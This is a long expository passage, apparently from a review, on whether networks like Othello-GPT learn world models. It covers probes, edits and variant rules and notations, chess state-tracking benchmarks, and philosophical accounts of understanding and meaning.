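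Suppose both games are equally likely, Classic allows ten moves, NoMidFlip allows eight, and six moves are legal in both. The network should give each shared move a probability of 0.5/10 + 0.5/8 = 11.25%, each move legal only in Classic 5%, and each move legal only in NoMidFlip 6.25%. To predict these probabilities, it needs information about both boards and about how likely each game is.

Chawla and colleagues found that the network uses nearly the same directions for both games on squares where the boards usually match, and more distinct directions where they often differ. In the last layer, the chance that a square differs between the two boards explained 95% of the variation in how dissimilar its directions were. The "empty" directions were almost identical, as expected, since the same squares are always occupied in both games.

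The signal for which game is being played develops mainly in layers 4 and 5. The feed-forward part of layer 4 responds to squares where the two boards differ, one attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on, and the feed-forward part of layer 5 processes it further. Chawla and colleagues tested these parts by changing their outputs on openings that were still legal in both games. Among moves legal in exactly one game, the share of probability on Classic moves was 0.48 before the edit, 0.68 after an edit towards Classic and 0.01 after an edit towards NoMidFlip. A similar edit to the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

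Classic and DelFlank produce a different result because their games soon diverge. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal in Classic after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one after twelve. A longer sequence of moves that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from a Classic game. On such sequences, the probe for the Classic board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, but the DelFlank probe was 67% accurate.

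This is close to the control with false rules described earlier, which probes the same activations for boards under two sets of rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chawla and colleagues fitted the DelFlank probe to ordinary DelFlank games, which look very different from these lists. They would need to fit a new probe to the DelFlank boards for these same lists.

Chawla and colleagues partly restored the DelFlank board by adding a direction for that game early in the network. Adding it at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%. The same kind of edit at layer 5 hardly changed the predicted moves. In this network, the choice between games therefore affects how later layers compute the board, whereas in the Classic–NoMidFlip network it mainly affects which moves follow from boards it has already computed. The researchers trained each network only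 once, so the details might differ in another run.

### When notations share a few moves

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, asked whether a network trained on several notations learns a shared representation of the board without help. They kept the standard rules and created three kinds of notation. The atomic kind has one token per move, the split kind has one to three, and the compositional kind gives the column and row separately. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million games, each in a randomly chosen notation.

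A two-layer probe was fitted to games in one notation and tested on games in another. Some networks had a few anchor tokens, each of which stood for the same move in both notations. The table gives the probe's accuracy at layer 6.

| Pair of notations | No anchors | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
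| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Without anchors, the probe did worse than a guess based only on the square and the move number, which is right about 62% of the time. With four anchors, it did almost as well as on its own notation. Edits followed the same pattern. Without alignment, editing with the other notation's probe left 2.75 errors per position, about the same as no edit (2.68), while the original probe left 0.28. With alignment, the two probes left 0.20 and 0.19.

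Hua and colleagues conclude that networks don't reliably learn a shared representation from several notations without anchors, but the Iago result suggests that this may be too strong. A probe for Classic would also fail if applied directly to Iago, since the similarity between their directions is only 0.03, but the two boards have almost the same structure after a rotation. Hua and colleagues tested direct transfer, so their unaligned networks could also contain two boards that differ mainly by a rotation. Anchors would then affect whether the boards use the same directions, rather than whether they have the same structure.

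Some of Hua and colleagues' probes produced an almost perfect board with black and white reversed. They counted this as success because the reversed board contains the same information. The mine/theirs coding may explain the reversal. If the two-layer probe works out colours by combining the mine/theirs labels with whose turn it is, it would reverse every colour when the turn signal had opposite signs in the two notations.

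Hua and colleagues trained networks on games with the same three opening moves, then fine-tuned them on varied games in one notation. Even when a network represented the board the same way in both notations, fine-tuning did not improve its move predictions in the other notation unless both used the same output tokens. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed the parts of the network that turn the board into moves in a particular notation.

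### Seven families of model

Yuan and Søgaard varied the architecture instead. Four of the seven models whose error rates appeared earlier (GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) predict a sequence from left to right with a single stack of layers. The other three (T5, Flan-T5 and BART) read the input with one stack and produce the output with another. Neither design was consistently better, and earlier training on text often made the models worse at Othello. Othello-GPT's design is evidently not necessary for learning legal moves.

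Yuan and Søgaard avoided probes when testing whether the models also learn the same representation. They argue that a probe can pick up accidental correlations, and that it doesn't show how information is arranged across the whole network, so it misses properties such as the spatial relations between squares. Lee and colleagues later partly answered the second objection by finding the board's layout in the probe directions.

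Yuan and Søgaard's alternative came from research on translating words between languages.

1. Give two models the same games and save the final-layer activations, F₁ and F₂, at each move.
2. Find a linear map W that brings WF₁ as close as possible to F₂. In the supervised version, the procedure uses matching positions from 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, it has no matching pairs to start from and first learns to make the two sets of activations hard to tell apart.
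3. Measure the cosine similarity of the aligned activations on other games.

For seven pairs of models, the similarity on synthetic games was 74–93% with supervision and 73–97% without it. On championship games, it was 69–90% with supervision and 76–96% without it. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

Yuan and Søgaard's alignment result is weaker evidence for several reasons. The method compares models with each other but not with the board, so two models that had learned the same move statistics could also score highly. All activations probably vary with the move number, which could account for some of the similarity. Yuan and Søgaard don't give a score for untrained models or random vectors, and Chawla and colleagues' random vectors reached 0.68 after alignment, though with a different kind of data. The aligned models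 had also trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, 24–38% of such models' top predictions were illegal moves, so they tracked the game poorly.

One pair, BART and Mistral, scored 97.2% on synthetic games without supervision but only 79.1% with it. This is hard to explain if the score measures how well the models represent the same positions, since the supervised method receives the correct pairs. The abstract also reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right squares on a board, but the results tables contain only similarities between models. Yuan and Søgaard found that the squares with the most similar vectors are often neighbours, but this is evidence only about the board's layout.

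### Chess without a probe

Chess is a way to test whether the result depends on Othello's unusual rules. A chess board is in some ways easier to track from a move list than an Othello board, because most moves change only two squares and pieces never change colour. But chess has six kinds of piece, and each moves differently.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) found a way to test whether a network tracks the position using only its predictions. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by an ending square. After the moves e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4 and h7h6, they could add "f1" and have the network complete the move. The bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it may have treated the piece as something other than a bishop.

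They also trained networks on games in which some moves were written with the type of piece first. Given a prompt such as "N", for knight, these networks could answer with the square where a knight stands. The table gives the share of correct answers in 1,000 positions, each reached after 51–100 moves by a sequence that wasn't in the training data. "Next piece" is the piece the player moved next, and "other piece" is any other piece that could legally move.

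| Training games | Legal ending square, next piece | Legal ending square, other piece | Location of next piece | Location of other piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The location results come from networks that received some information about the pieces during training, so they don't show what a network can learn from moves alone. The last of these networks could locate the other piece almost perfectly, but it found a legal ending square for that piece only 93.1% of the time. So part of the difficulty seems to be in applying the rules rather than tracking the pieces. This fits the errors that adversarial sequences later exposed in other chess networks.

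Toshniwal and colleagues also limited each attention layer to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, the share of predicted ending squares that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. Older moves evidently matter, but the high score suggests that recent moves are enough for many predictions. The test is inexact because information from older moves can still reach the prediction through several layers.

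### Board and player skill in human chess games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) applied the Othello methods to chess. The network learned to predict real games one character at a time, without being given the rules. Using linear probes, Karvonen found a representation of the board, and editing it changed the network's predictions in ways that supported this finding. The results agree with those Davis and colleagues later got by editing a different chess network.

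These networks learned from human games, so the weaker results for the championship version of Othello-GPT don't mean that training on human games prevents a network from learning an editable board representation. But Davis and colleagues' network trained on hundreds of times as many games, which gave it an advantage.

Knowing how strong the players are helps predict moves in human games, but not in random ones. Karvonen found that the network estimates player skill, and contrasted activations to find a direction that represents it. Adding this direction to the network's activations increased its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

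The skill result extends the world-model reading beyond the board, because player skill is part of the process that produces human games. It is less direct evidence that the network tracks the position, because the network might estimate skill from openings and other familiar sequences without evaluating each move. The 2.6 figure is a ratio, so the absolute gain could be modest if the original win rate was low.

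### What newer chess benchmarks measure

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks to output the full position after every move of 10 million human games. Each position has 75 labels, covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and the move counters. An answer is correct only if all 75 labels are right. Because the networks are trained directly on board positions, the benchmark tests whether they can learn to update the board, not whether a representation of it emerges from predicting moves.

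The table shows the share of correct positions for the largest networks, which have 35–43 million weights. SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each move. The middle column uses random games cut to the same lengths as the human games.

| Network | Human games | Random games, matched lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
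| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

Human games alone were therefore enough for these networks to learn rules that mostly work in random games. The much larger drop in the last column comes mainly from the length of the games. Full random games last 328 moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games, counting each player's moves separately. Some of the errors are also only in the counters. Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right in 87% of positions from full random games, but both counters right in only 66%.

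The results also suggest that depth matters for transformers. With one layer, the transformer got 27% of human positions exactly right, compared with 41–52% for the recurrent networks. With six layers, it nearly matched them. This is consistent with Othello-GPT being limited by its eight layers, a limit that recurrent networks avoid by updating the board move by move.

General-purpose language models face a different task, because they learned from ordinary text and must write out the position when asked. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the moves of real games and asked for the board. They took random sequences of four moves that were legal on the board it gave and checked how many were also legal on the real board. The average share that were legal fell from about 60% after five moves of the game to 1.5% after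 fifty. If the chance of staying legal were the same at each of the four moves, that chance would have fallen from 88% to 35%.

Harang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o still produced a legal next move nearly every time. We would expect this if the model relied on frequent patterns, but a model can use a position that it cannot write out correctly in standard notation. The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

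Blindfold chess, in which a model receives only the moves, gives some evidence about newer systems. *ChessArena* (2025) found that models struggled to reconstruct the board and that OpenAI's o3 was the only reasoning model to play satisfactorily. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents blindfold games by the model Fugu against three unnamed frontier models and a version of the chess program Stockfish limited to expert strength. The developer selected these games and gave no win rate, so they show that such play is possible but not how reliable it is. Reasoning models can also write down the board as they work, so success at blindfold chess doesn't show that the board is represented in their activations.

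### Which findings recur

| Finding | Other Othello rules or notations | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Networks learn mostly legal moves from move lists | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probes can read the board | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the board changes the predicted moves | Often, but not under some rules without flips | Yes, though less reliably |
| A probe finds far more than a record of who played where | Apparently tested only in standard Othello | Apparently untested |
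| Networks treat equal boards almost perfectly alike | Apparently tested only in standard Othello | Not shown, and adversarial sequences cause illegal moves |
| Boards in two notations match after a rotation | Yes, in one network | Apparently untested |
| Networks estimate player skill | Not useful in random games | Yes |

The evidence that a network can learn an editable board is therefore broader than the evidence that it tracks the board consistently. The strongest results against the frequent-pattern reading are Garg's floors and the near-perfect score on equal boards, and both come from standard Othello with random training games. Computing a floor for chess would show how much of the board a probe could recover from simple facts such as where each piece last moved.

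## From a board representation to understanding

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, drew a conclusion from Othello-GPT that reaches well beyond Othello. Writing in the newsletter *The Batch*, he took the experiments as evidence that "LLMs build world models", and linked the complexity of such models to a qualified kind of understanding. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, examines the statement and notes that Ng also acknowledged the lack of an agreed scientific test of understanding. The inference runs roughly like this:

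1. The network represents the board.
2. It uses this representation to predict moves.
3. A system that represents the state of something and uses it to make predictions understands that thing, at least to some extent.
4. So the network understands Othello to some extent.

Probes and edits can test whether the network represents the board and uses it. But the conclusion also depends on step 3, which they can't test because it is a claim about what understanding is. Ng's version needs the further premise that a result for a small network trained on one game carries over to large language models trained on text.

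Kenneth Li, first author of the original Othello-GPT study, was more cautious. He compared the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two friends call out Othello moves, and one day starts calling out legal moves itself. A grid of seeds on its perch matches the discs on the board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Wu points out that Li declined to infer understanding or intelligence from this story.

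### A definition of a world model

In a 2025 paper, Li and colleagues proposed asking whether a network has a world model instead of whether it understands. Their full definition of a world model, introduced informally earlier, splits the network at a chosen layer.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world that produces the data | A game in progress |
| α | How the world becomes data | Writing down the moves |
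| X | The input | The move list |
| f₁ | The computation up to the chosen layer | The earlier layers |
| Z | The activations at that layer | The residual stream |
| f₂ | The rest of the computation | The later layers |
| Y | The output | Scores for the 60 squares |
| M | A simplified model of the world | Mine, theirs or empty for each square |
| φ | A map from the world to the model | Looking at the board and labelling it |
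| g | A map from the activations to the model | A linear probe |

The network contains a world model if

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where the functions apply from right to left. In Othello, this means that writing down the moves, running the earlier layers and applying the probe gives the same labels as looking at the board. Both g and φ must be simple. Otherwise one could pick any function of the activations, call its output the model, and satisfy the equation automatically.

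Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function h of the input gives the same result, so that h = g ∘ f₁ has no solution. For example, linear operations on counts of which words occur together already recover some relations between countries and their capitals, so finding those relations inside a language model doesn't show that the model worked them out. Similarly, by a theorem of Takens, a long enough series of single measurements of a physical system generally contains a smooth copy of the whole system, even if the system has many variables.

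For Othello-GPT, the natural comparison is a linear probe on the move list. On standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues' scores imply that a probe on the network recovers about nine tenths of what the move-list probe misses. Their standard-noflip network fails this comparison because a linear probe can recover the whole board from the moves alone.

A world model is emergent, in this paper's sense, if no simple function k of the output recovers it, that is, if no such k satisfies k ∘ f₂ = g. Finding sentiment inside a network trained to report sentiment would be unsurprising, because the output already gives it. Othello-GPT's output reveals part of the board, since a legal square must be empty. But different boards can have the same legal moves, so even a perfect prediction of the next move doesn't determine the rest of the board.

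The network must also use the model. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if it fixes the entire output, f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂. A weaker condition requires only that it fix some aspect of the output. If q extracts that aspect, then

q ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the writer's sentiment, even though sentiment alone can't determine the next character. Holding that neuron at zero or one made the network write negative or positive text, respectively. In Othello-GPT, the aspect is which moves are legal, and the edits show that the network's predictions of legal moves depend on its internal board.

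For the network trained on random games, the board may come close to being causally complete, because an ideal forecast of random play depends only on the board. The bottleneck that Brodjian and colleagues found in the middle layers is consistent with this. The championship network has to predict which legal move a person would choose, so it needs more than a list of legal squares.

One technical difficulty is where to edit. The definition requires Z to include everything the later computation can use, which in a transformer means the activations at all move positions in a layer. The original edits changed only the last position, but in several layers. Li and colleagues treated these as a combination of single-layer edits and expected someone to find a strong method for editing one layer. Brodjian and colleagues later edited a single layer, which worked well on standard Othello, though they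 too changed only the last position.

By this definition, the network trained on synthetic games has a learned, emergent and causal world model. The criteria are deliberately weak. They require the network only to represent the current state, not to predict what an action would lead to. The world model can also be approximate and explain only part of the network's behaviour. Li and colleagues do not claim that a world model amounts to understanding, and they call the question of whether a network "understands" its input "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings".

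### Accounts on which Othello-GPT understands something

Two recent philosophical accounts accept a version of step 3. They start from different ideas about what understanding is, and both allow for degrees or kinds of it.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a minimal account meant to apply to machines as well as people. A system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

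- part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the thing
- the model tracks the property without memorising it
- stable links connect the parts of the model to parts of the thing
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately

Freeborn explains memorising in terms of compression. If D is the data and H is a hypothesis about them, the hypothesis compresses the data when

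L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest description in bits. A table of stored games achieves no compression, because it grows with every game.

A rough calculation suggests that Othello-GPT compresses its training data, but less than a program containing the rules would. Recording which of the remaining squares each move filled takes about 270 bits for a game of 58 moves. Recording which legal move was played takes only about 190, because there are about ten legal moves per turn. Over 20 million games, this saves about 1.6 billion bits. The network's 25 million weights take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each, or about half the saving. A program containing the rules would save just as much and take up only some thousands of bits.

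Compression alone would not distinguish a world model from repeated patterns, because common move patterns also shorten the description. Freeborn therefore also requires the regularities to be stable, meaning that predictions should stay about the same when a change to the situation leaves the relevant structure intact. Two move orders that reach the same Othello board provide a natural test, and the network trained on synthetic games does far better on it than the one trained on championship games.

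Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game and the board, but argues that such understanding is usually "fractured", meaning that it is a patchwork rather than a unified theory. The parts of a unified theory support one another, so evidence for one part is evidence for the rest. Othello-GPT's heuristics fit the description of a patchwork because a rule that works for one column gives no reason to expect that a separately learned rule for another column will work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also discussed the contrast between world models and heuristics in essays on language models in 2025.

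Freeborn's example of a more unified network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It was trained on 60% of the possible pairs and soon answered nearly all of those correctly, but failed on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply, and its scores showed a simple structure based on the sum. Nobody has found a comparably compact procedure for tracking the board in Othello-GPT.

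Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three grades by what the network connects:

| Grade | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Brings different descriptions of a thing under one internal feature | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds in several languages and to pictures |
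| State of the world | Connects features into facts and, in the dynamic form, updates them | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Finds a compact rule behind many facts | Remainders after addition |

They describe Othello-GPT as a clear case of dynamic understanding of the state of the world. On their account, a network can understand the position on the board without grasping the rules as a unifying principle. This distinction fits the evidence better than a single yes-or-no answer to whether the network understands Othello.

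They also argue that the network represents the squares as a system rather than as isolated facts, because in the championship network, changing squares far from a move can lower that move's probability, as one would expect if it considered the whole position as an expert does. But the same network is inconsistent on equal boards. Its sensitivity to distant squares might reflect a grasp of strategy or associations with familiar games, and the maps of influential squares can't show which.

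### States without explanations

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), whose case studies Wu discusses, doubt that tracking states is enough for richer forms of understanding. A world model may represent every state and every change between states without capturing the insight that explains them.

In Othello, a disc in a corner can never change colour, because a captured disc has to lie between two others and a corner has no square beyond it. A network could label corner discs correctly throughout every game without representing that reason. It might have learned separately, for each corner, that a disc there never changes colour. Du and colleagues found possible features for stable discs, but these are too uncertain to show whether a network represents the reason.

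One reply is that many people also understand a game without being able to explain it. Freeborn allows for this with the example of a physicist who catches a ball without calculating its path. The physicist's brain has captured regularities in the ball's motion, though not in a form anyone could write down. If such tacit skill counts as understanding, the lack of an explicit reason doesn't disqualify Othello-GPT. But there is no evidence so far that the network can say or work out why something happens, which a stricter definition of understanding would require.

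### Using a map and making one

Wu accepts that a network can have a meaningful representation, use it, and draw correct conclusions in new cases, and asks what else follows from this. Wu first compares two systems that have the same correct map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give the same answers to every question about connections and shortest paths. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections among six places in a new environment. One system builds a new map, but the other keeps the old one because it has no procedure for turning reports into a map. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference.

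Wu therefore distinguishes five capacities. In Wu's view, the Othello edits show that the network can apply a structure it has acquired. The other entries in the table extend Wu's scheme to results described earlier.

| Capacity | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Recognise the same thing in different presentations | The synthetic network treats nearly all equal boards alike |
| Apply an acquired structure to new cases | It predicts legal moves in new games and on edited boards |
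| Acquire a structure from a full description | Its 60 tokens cannot express a new rule |
| Acquire a structure from examples | Training achieved this for Othello, but there is no evidence that the trained network can do it for another game |
| Retain and reuse what it has acquired | Its fixed weights retain Othello, but nothing from one game carries over to the next |

The fourth entry depends on which system is being judged. The training procedure and the network together learned Othello from examples. The trained network alone has fixed weights, and its success at Othello doesn't show that it could learn a new game. Beckmann and Queloz make a related distinction between a crystallized understanding of principles, fixed during training, and a fluid one, in which a model identifies a new principle while in use.

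Chawla and colleagues' networks trained on two games come slightly closer to learning from examples, since they infer from the moves which set of rules applies. They only choose between games they were trained on, but Wu's own example is similarly modest, since its system uses labelled cases to choose among six possible criteria.

Wu's distinction clarifies Ng's claim without refuting it. If "understanding" means having a board representation and using it to find legal moves, the evidence supports Ng's claim for Othello. The claim needs different evidence if "understanding" suggests that the network could learn other games as a bright child would. Ng did not say this, although Wu cites another commentator who compared the result to the way smart kids learn.

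### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) object to an earlier step in the inference. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on the form of language never encounters what speakers intend. In their best-known example, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

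They also consider a model trained on Java programs with no information about what the programs do when run. They argue that it would be unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because nothing in its training indicated what running a program means. Othello-GPT is in a similar situation, since a move list is like a program and the resulting board is like its output. Othello-GPT was never given a board, but it developed an internal representation that matches one.

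It could do so because the moves carry evidence about the board. In the two five-move games compared earlier, for example, White's legal replies differ because of the colour of one disc. A large enough collection of games therefore contains evidence of that colour, even though no token stands for it. In this case, form provided enough information to recover a hidden state.

This answers the claim that a model trained on form can learn only the surface of its data, but it doesn't settle what the network's states mean. Nothing in the training indicates that f5 is a place on a board, or that people play the game for fun. The network would be equally suited to a card game with exactly the same structure of legal moves. Chawla and colleagues' results with scrambled notation support this, since the internal representations of boards written in two sets of names have nearly the same structure after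 a rotation.

One could reply that, in Othello, a square's meaning is just its role in the game. People can play by exchanging coordinates, and the material of the discs doesn't matter. Freeborn adds that a model can be about something through fixed links within the working system, such as the convention that assigns each token to a square. A sceptic can object that people supplied this convention. The reply is also much weaker for a word like "bear", which refers to an animal as well as having a role in sentences, so success with Othello doesn't refute Bender and Koller's view of natural language.

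### Decodable but not represented

Another objection accepts the probe results but denies that the network represents anything. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with jet streams in a climate model. The model may have no variable for a jet stream, but a program with the right background knowledge can find a jet stream in the simulated winds. Few people would say the model understands jet streams, so the sceptic asks why a decoder's success with Othello should be different.

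They reply that linear probes can read the board, that the probe's directions reproduce its layout, and that edits change the predicted moves.

A linear probe's success is weak evidence on its own, as the standard-noflip network shows. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that the probing method could produce some of the spatial pattern, because the original study found a fainter version with random projections of the moves. The edits are much stronger evidence, but they don't fully distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model, since changing the simulated winds that make up a jet stream would also change the forecast.

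The role of training may distinguish Othello-GPT's board directions from a jet stream in a climate model. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection, which gives internal states the function of representing something. Training presumably kept the board directions because reading the right colours from them improved Othello-GPT's predictions. The jet stream arises from equations that programmers wrote for air in general, and nothing selected that pattern for its usefulness in forecasting.

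Millière and Buckner give a more exact standard, drawn from mainstream philosophical theories. An activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Probes and edits address the first two requirements, but misrepresentation has received less attention. An edited board is in a sense false, since it contradicts the move list, and the network behaves as if it were true, but the experimenter caused that error.

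Naturally occurring errors would be more convincing evidence. Researchers could collect Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves and check whether they would have been legal on the board that the probe reads from the middle layers. If many would have been, the network's errors would be consistent with an incorrect internal representation of the board. Balogh and Jelasity's similar test in chess found few such cases, but it examined only the last layer.

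### From a closed game to ordinary text

Othello is an unusually favourable subject because the move list determines the whole state. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit fly in biology and warn against extrapolating from it to an open-ended, noisy world. Text leaves out most of what is true of a situation and is sometimes false. A model can also often predict the next word from a small part of the situation, so training may not favour a complete representation.

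Yuan and Søgaard's results don't close this gap, because they trained their models on Othello moves. Beckmann and Queloz cite this work as extending the Othello findings to more recent and larger language models. It does test other network designs, but it provides little evidence about what such models learn from ordinary text.

Freeborn argues that two separate questions about language models need different evidence. One is whether the model understands language, and the other is whether this gives it an understanding of the world that language describes. In Othello the notation is so simple that the first question hardly arises.

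Li and colleagues expect that general-purpose models will have at most local world models, which work for only some kinds of input. They cite a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, who gave a tuned language model English descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Probes recovered the resulting state from the model's activations better than chance but far from perfectly. There was no evidence that this state representation explained any of the model's behaviour on other text.

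Direct evidence from large models is mixed. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature influences the output, but Wu cautions that such an extreme setting doesn't establish everything the model can recognise or infer about the bridge in normal use. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than by recalling stored answers or following the general rules.

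Othello-GPT therefore shows that training on next-token prediction can produce a world model. It doesn't show how often this happens in models trained on text, or in which areas. Finding out would require running the same sequence of tests on a large model in a domain with a known state, such as a story in which objects move between rooms. Researchers would have to compare the probe's results with what simple cues in the text already reveal, edit the model's representation of the state, and check whether different descriptions of the same events lead to the same predictions.

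### Statistics and state tracking together

A network can track the state of the board because it has learned statistics, although people often present "it has a world model" and "it has only learned statistics" as opposites. Othello-GPT learned about captures entirely from regularities in move lists. That origin doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether the trained network, given a new list, computes the board on the way to a prediction.

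The capture rule is a regularity in the data. It is harder to find than the fact that d6, f4 and f6 are the only replies to f5, but it applies to far more cases. As a network gets better at predicting such data, tracking the board becomes one of the best ways to reduce its remaining errors. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that knowing what task a language model was trained on tells us little about how it performs that task.

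The frequent-pattern reading is that the network learned from statistics and does not track the game. But a network can learn from statistics and still track the board, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

### Disagreements about evidence and about the word

Some of the remaining disputes would end if researchers ran the right experiment. Others would continue even if everyone agreed on all the results.

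| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the championship network use a complete board? | Evidence | Edits and consistency tests on boards from human games |
| Does a compact procedure lie behind the heuristics? | Evidence | A fuller account of the computation, or smaller networks |
| Does a patchwork of heuristics that tracks the board count as understanding? | Word | A choice between grades of understanding |
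| Does understanding require grasping explanations? | Word | An account of what understanding is for |
| Can the trained network learn a new game from examples? | Evidence | A test with its weights fixed |
| Must it be able to do so to understand Othello? | Word | A decision about which capacities the term includes |
| Can a structure have meaning without contact with the world? | Mostly word | A theory of meaning |
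| Do large language models track the situations that texts describe? | Evidence | Separate tests in each domain |

Whether we say a model "understands" a game still matters in practice, because people draw conclusions from the word. Someone who hears that Othello-GPT understands Othello may expect it to play well. The synthetic version learned from random moves, and its training did not favor winning ones, so there is no reason to expect skill. Saying that it tracks the position and predicts legal moves would not create that expectation.
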